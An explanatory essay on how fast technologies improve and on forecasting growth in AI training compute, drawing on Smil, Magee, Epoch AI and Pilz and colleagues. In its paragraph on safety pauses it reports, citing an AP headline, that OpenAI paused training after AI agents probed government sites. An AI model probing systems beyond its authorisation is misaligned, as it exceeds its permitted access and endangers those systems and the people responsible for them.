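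Vaclav Smil, who writes about the history of energy and technology, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* that Moore's Law has misled people into expecting rapid progress everywhere. He says the technologies that supply food, energy, materials and transport mostly improve by 1.5% to 3% a year.

American corn yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950. The efficiency of steam turbines in power stations rose by about 1.5% a year during the twentieth century, and the efficiency of indoor lighting rose by 2.6% a year between 1881 and 2014. The fuel economy of new American cars rose from 13.5 miles per gallon in 1973 to 37 in 2014, or 2.5% a year. The energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010. The speed of intercontinental travel rose by 5.6% a year from the ocean liners of 1900 to the Boeing 707 of 1958, and has hardly risen since.

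A technology that improves by 2% a year doubles in 35 years. In that time, a number that doubles every two years, as in Moore's Law, grows about 185,000-fold.

Smil's choice of units makes the contrast look larger, however. Many of his examples are efficiencies, which have a fixed upper limit. A power station that turns 40% of its heat into electricity can become at most 2.5 times more efficient, while the number of transistors on a chip has no similarly close limit. The choice of units also matters for lighting, whose efficiency rose by 2.6% a year, while the light from a single LED lamp grew by 44% a year between 1972 and 2009, as fast as the number of transistors on a processor. LEDs were extremely dim at first, so they could improve quickly for decades before they mattered much to lighting as a whole.

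Smil's and Magee's examples are both selective. Half of Magee's 30 technologies improved by more than about 16% a year, and only hybrid corn improved by less than 3%. Magee needed technologies with long records of performance, and people are more likely to keep such records for things that are improving. Smil picked the technologies that modern life depends on most. His list is the better guide to how soon a country can replace its power stations.

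Faster, Please!'s *What's so funny 'bout peace, love, and exponential economic growth?* describes a 2023 essay in which Smil treats talk of exponential growth outside information technology as hype. He is right about the rates but, like Kelly, seems to use "exponential" to mean growing roughly as fast as chips improve.

Even Smil made an exception in 2022 for the explosive power of weapons, which he argued had outdone Moore's Law. Climateer Investing's *Vaclav Smil* (2023) reprints part of his article.

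### What a record can prove

A record rate of improvement proves that a particular technology could improve that fast, measured in that unit, for as long as the rate lasted. Wireless communication has improved faster than processors, which refutes the claim that nothing can. But processors face different technical problems, so this doesn't show that they could have improved faster. Similarly, a 1,000-fold fall in the cost of sequencing within four years doesn't show that any technology could keep up that pace for twenty.

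A record of past improvement is much weaker evidence that a faster pace is impossible. At the company that led the disk industry, disk density grew by 25% a year for more than thirty years up to 1989. Within the next decade, disks were improving at four times that rate.

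## What this means for extrapolating AI training compute

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, has grown much faster than any technology in Magee's collection improved. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, it has risen fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Optical communication, the fastest-improving technology Magee's group measured, did not quite double in performance each year.

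Training compute can grow without any improvement in technology. A company can double it by running the same chips for twice as long or by buying a second identical set. Moore's Law is about how many components fit on one chip, so it can explain only part of the growth in training compute. After four years, fivefold yearly growth gives 5⁴ = 625 times as much training compute, while a doubling every two years gives only four times as much.

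### Chips, speed and time

Suppose that a training run uses N chips for T seconds, that each chip has a top speed of S operations per second, and that the run achieves a share U of that speed. Then

training compute = N × S × U × T.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a language model released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. The chips were Nvidia H100s, which can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes that training runs achieve 40% of the chips' top speed. At 40%, the two low estimates give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and the two high ones give 5.7 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

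Training compute is the product of several parts, so its yearly growth factor is the product of theirs. Epoch AI measured three of these growth factors for the models with the most training compute since 2018.

| Part of training compute | Growth per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 8.2-fold |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 5.5-fold |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 4.0-fold |
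| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17-fold | 302-fold |

The three parts multiply to 3.65 instead of 4.17 because Epoch AI did not have all three figures for every model. U seems to have grown about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models and left U out. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the remaining quarter or so.

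Only the speed of each chip has much to do with Moore's Law. Its growth factor of 1.41 a year is equivalent to doubling every two years, but the match is partly a coincidence. Chips also got faster at AI work by calculating with shorter numbers, which allows more calculations per second. Pilz and colleagues explain that developers mostly used 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, then 16-bit numbers, and are now moving to 8-bit ones.

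The measured rate of progress depends on the number format. Between the mid-2000s and 2025, the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers, every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers, and every 2.05 to 3.79 years for 64-bit numbers, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

Chips can't keep getting faster for long by using shorter numbers. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings. If each halving doubled the speed, chips would become eight times faster, which equals about 16 months of fivefold yearly growth.

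Pilz and colleagues studied data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. The leader in 2019 was Summit, a US government machine with about 28,000 chips, and by March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000.

The performance of company-owned AI supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year with 16-bit numbers and 3.0-fold with the fastest format each machine supports, so using shorter number formats added roughly 11% a year. Training runs also got 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying 3.0 by 1.4 gives growth of about 4.2-fold a year, which matches the growth in training compute that Pilz and colleagues cite for 2018 to 2024. However, the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

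### What remains if spending stops growing

Another way to divide the same growth is by money:

training compute = spending × operations per dollar.

This breakdown overlaps with the earlier one because extra chips and longer runs both count as spending here. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the fivefold growth in training compute, though the figures don't all cover the same years. Pilz and colleagues cite an older estimate that training costs grew only 2.4-fold a year.

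If spending on the largest training run stayed constant, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance improved, by a factor of 1.49⁴ ≈ 4.9 over four years. Increasing compute by a factor of 625 would also require about 127 times as much spending. Using fewer chips for longer would not reduce that spending, because renting 500 chips for 200 days costs as much as renting 1,000 for 100 days.

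The 49% gain was also uneven. Epoch AI found that price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100. Some of the gain came from lower inflation-adjusted prices rather than better chips. In early 2023, a dollar spent on H100s bought 80% as much performance as it did at the 2025 price of the same chip.

Two other datasets give somewhat lower rates. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year while performance grew 2.5-fold, so each dollar bought about 32% more performance every year. Their cost estimates can be off by a factor of three. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* estimates that launch prices doubled every 5.03 years. Since 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, price-performance doubled almost exactly every two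 years.

Over four years, the three rates give growth factors of 3.0, 4.0 and 4.9. A two-year doubling is therefore a reasonable first guess for the price-performance of AI chips, even though transistor density now grows more slowly than that. But price-performance accounts for only a small part of the growth in training compute.

### OpenAI's trend line of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an early attempt to measure how fast training compute grows, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, while doubling every two years would have produced only sevenfold growth. The trend ran from AlexNet, which recognised objects in photographs, to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself.

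Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold a year. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued two months later that such growth would quickly become too expensive. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation every year, spending has to rise about eightfold a year to sustain that growth. At that rate, a training run that cost $10 million would be followed five years later by one that cost $330 billion.

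Carey was right that the trend OpenAI reported in 2018 could not last. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months. From 2018 to 2026, that rate gives 140,000-fold growth, while OpenAI's rate gives over 300 million-fold. Extrapolating OpenAI's trend to 2026 would therefore have given an estimate about 2,000 times too high.

Part of the mistake was the choice of models. Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master out of its own trend because most of their computation went into simulating games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Moore's 1975 graph was similarly selective.

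Epoch AI also suggests, without much confidence, that growth really slowed. Early researchers used small groups of chips and could easily add more, but beyond about 10²² operations they needed large dedicated machines. OpenAI and Moore both based their first trend lines on about six years of data, so a short record can lead to a good forecast or a very bad one.

### Forecasting from companies' plans

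If plans drive the growth, a forecaster should look at what companies have paid for, such as chips, land and electricity. According to *Trends in AI*, a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. A forecaster in late 2026 should therefore be able to learn a good deal about the machines of 2028 from construction sites and power contracts, but little about those of 2031.

The largest known AI data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The next record on Epoch AI's list is Meta's Hyperion, which should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would grow from 1.5 million to about 6 million by January 2028, so the known plans imply slower growth than the trend. Another company might still overtake Meta with a site that isn't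 publicly known.

Capital budgets are a less precise guide to training compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year, but some of this pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of older systems. Companies also use their chips for much more than training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final training runs account for less than half of AI companies' spending on research and development compute.

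GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how far a training run can depart from the money available. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its predecessor, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains. Meanwhile OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the last. Had GPT-5 continued this pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

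Epoch AI's explanation involves the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge amount of data, mostly by predicting text. In post-training, developers improve its behaviour and its performance on particular tasks. Most language models had used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training.

Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much better use of post-training. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training could now match an earlier one with $200 million, with $2 million spent on post-training in each case. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments, data and time, and competitors were already ahead at coding.

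The switch could not reduce training compute for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million of post-training in the illustration would become $200 million after eight months, as much as the original pre-training. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next main model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but warned that the growth might not last.

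Safety decisions can also change the timing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

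A short pause has a small effect on a trend line. With fivefold yearly growth, a two-week delay leaves training compute on a given date 6% lower than it would have been, and a three-month delay leaves it a third lower. Builders can keep working on data centres during a pause, so a company might later make up the difference with a larger run. Competitors can also keep training models, and Epoch AI's trend follows the five largest, whichever company trains them. A long pause by several companies would have a larger effect, which could not have been predicted from a trend line.

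Companies' plans also depend on each other's results. Pilz and colleagues describe a "reinforcing cycle" in which investment pays for better machines, which produce more capable AI systems, which attract users and further investment. This resembles the planning view of Moore's Law, but it isn't quite a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the cycle could run without anyone forecasting training compute, as long as the products earned money. It would become one if companies bought chips because they expected training compute to keep growing and thought they had to keep up.

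If revenue disappointed, a cycle that runs on revenue would slow down, whereas one that runs on expectations could continue for as long as investors believed in it. Pilz and colleagues think the growth ultimately depends on AI products being valuable enough to justify the investment.

### Forecasting from the trend line

A forecaster who treats the growth in AI training compute as an unplanned trend can extend it, but should give a range. Epoch AI's 90% range for recent growth is fourfold to sixfold a year, which compounds over four years to between 256-fold (4⁴) and 1,296-fold (6⁴). The real range is wider because unexpected events add further errors, as they do in Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology costs.

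One extrapolation has already had a small test, over just 20 months. Pilz and colleagues started from Colossus in March 2025 and assumed that the leading machine would keep growing 2.5-fold a year in performance and twofold in power. This gives the equivalent of about 920,000 H100s and 950 megawatts for November 2026. The power forecast was very good, as the largest AI data centres were approaching a gigawatt. The performance forecast was too low by a factor of 1.6, as Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, though Epoch AI may count performance somewhat differently.

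Extending this trend for ten years is riskier than extending the fall in transistor costs. As transistors get cheaper, customers can more easily afford the next generation of chips, but training runs get more expensive as compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. If training compute grows fivefold a year and price-performance improves by 49% a year, a run on the trend line would cost about $64 billion four years after Grok 4 and over $700 billion after six, which is about as much as the largest cloud companies planned to invest in all of 2026.

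A trend line through the models with the most training compute does not show how much compute a leading model needs. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out in March 2023 used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold yearly growth would have given a factor of 56. The most compute used to train any model did keep growing at about that rate, but the models that used the most weren't always the best.

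### Forecasting from a maximum pace

Epoch AI reports that training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's Law, would have produced roughly sevenfold growth over the same period. A forecaster who treated Moore's Law as the maximum pace for any technology, including training compute, would therefore have been too low by a factor of more than 1,000. Even a cap at the pace of optical communication would have been too low by a factor of over 200.

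These caps fail because training compute also grows with spending, and an AI company can double its budget in a year. The number of components on a single chip has no equivalent source of growth. A cap on price-performance alone would have done better. At Moore's rate, price-performance would rise fourfold in four years, compared with 4.9-fold at the rate Epoch AI measured. But DNA sequencing became about 1,000 times cheaper in four years after a change of method, so even this cap is only a guess about AI chips.

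It is more useful to ask how long each part of the growth can continue. For example, Pilz and colleagues found that the computation leading AI supercomputers did per watt grew 1.34-fold each year. At that rate, a company that could not get more electricity at a site could raise performance there about 3.2-fold in four years by replacing its chips. This limit applies only to that site, so it doesn't show how much the company could grow by building another.

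### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, training runs for leading models will reach this limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029.

A simple model shows why waiting can be better than starting early. Suppose that a company wants to finish a model by a fixed date, that it can't change its equipment or methods during the run, and that the amount of useful training it can do per month grows continuously at a logarithmic rate g. If the run lasts L years, it has to start L years before the deadline, with correspondingly worse equipment and methods. The total is proportional to

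L × e^(−gL),

which is largest when L = 1/g. If useful training per month grows 3.8-fold a year, then g = ln 3.8 = 1.33 and the best length is 0.75 years, or nine months. A company that starts earlier gains extra months but loses more by using worse equipment.

If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Companies could make up for this by using more chips, but they would have to buy or rent them even faster than they do now.

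The world's supply of chips sets another limit. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the signs aren't statistically significant. The table shows what each of these rates would mean if it lasted four years.

| Assumption | Growth in training compute per year | After four years |
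|---|---|---|
| The recent trend continues | 5-fold | 625-fold |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6-fold | About 160-fold |
| The largest runs grow only as fast as new chip capacity | 2.5-fold | 39-fold |
| Spending stays constant | 1.49-fold | 4.9-fold |
| Moore's 1975 rate | 1.41-fold | 4-fold |

AI companies have been able to increase their computing capacity faster than the world's supply has grown because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. If they started with 25% and their share doubled each year, they would need all of it after two years. Epoch AI expects that once the top companies have a much larger share, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production. To speed up chip production, the industry would have to increase its investment,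 which was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Money is also becoming harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter (*AI data centers*). After that, the five companies as a group would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings to keep expanding at the same rate. They could still do so, but they will depend more on whether lenders and shareholders believe in AI.

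Electricity may be the hardest limit for a single site. If past trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues expect developers seeking that much power to run into problems with permits, equipment and local opposition. They consider power a more likely obstacle than the need for 2 million chips or the $200 billion hardware cost.

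Memory could also limit how much of a chip's speed a training run can use. A chip must fetch numbers from memory before calculating with them, and it sits idle if they arrive too slowly. In Nvidia's data-centre chips, the size and speed of the main memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At that rate, memory improves about eightfold in ten years, while 16-bit calculation becomes about 127 times faster. The chips would then spend more time waiting unless training runs did roughly 16 times as many calculations with each number fetched.

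Running AI models for users competes with training for the same memory. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's computing speed but can run some trained models about as well because its memory is fast. If demand from users keeps rising, a company may earn more by using its best memory to serve them than by using it to train a larger model. Training compute would then grow more slowly, even while total investment in AI kept growing.

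The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. Epoch AI also expects training runs to reach their most economical length around then. A slowdown at that point would be easy to miss at first, because the five largest models of a single year are a small sample and companies do not always disclose how they trained them.

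### Reasons to expect growth to continue

The companies that train the largest models were still quickly increasing their spending on computation in late 2026. According to *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion over the year.

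These amounts far exceed what such companies could pay from their own profits, but others can finance much of the construction. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That conclusion covers only the near future, and one fast-growing company is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

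Customers also wanted more than the industry could supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for the output of AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Axios points out that efficiency gains have not reduced total spending, because people use much more computation when it gets cheaper. Strong demand pays for new data centres that companies can later use for training, but for now it leaves fewer chips free for training.

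Chip production was rising quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026 and reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s. If total production grows as Pilz and colleagues consider plausible, manufacturers will make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030. A machine with 2 million chips would take between 1% and 27% of that output, so even the low end of production would be enough.

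The memory problem has looked less serious for the industry than for a single chip. *Our latest work* reports that the combined memory speed of the world's AI chips had grown 4.1-fold a year by March 2026. It grew much faster than the memory speed of each chip because companies kept buying more chips. Epoch AI also found that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

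Companies can work around the power limit by splitting a training run across several sites. Google DeepMind reportedly did this for Gemini 1.0, and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. The sites need fast connections to exchange results during training, but no single site needs 9 gigawatts. The largest site's power supply is therefore a poor guide to the largest possible run.

Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs required. A company willing to postpone experiments and serve fewer users could therefore also train a much larger model without waiting for a new data centre. But it could make this tenfold increase only once, and at the recent rate, training compute grows that much in less than a year and a half.

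Construction already under way makes another year or two of rapid growth likely, unless companies pause for longer. Growth of fivefold a year until 2030 is much harder to justify, because AI companies would have to keep taking a larger share of the world's chips while investment in those chips also kept rising. A forecast that starts near the recent rate and falls towards 2.5-fold a year would fit the known limits better. Even at 2.5-fold a year, training compute would grow 39-fold in four years, and most of that growth would still depend on spending.
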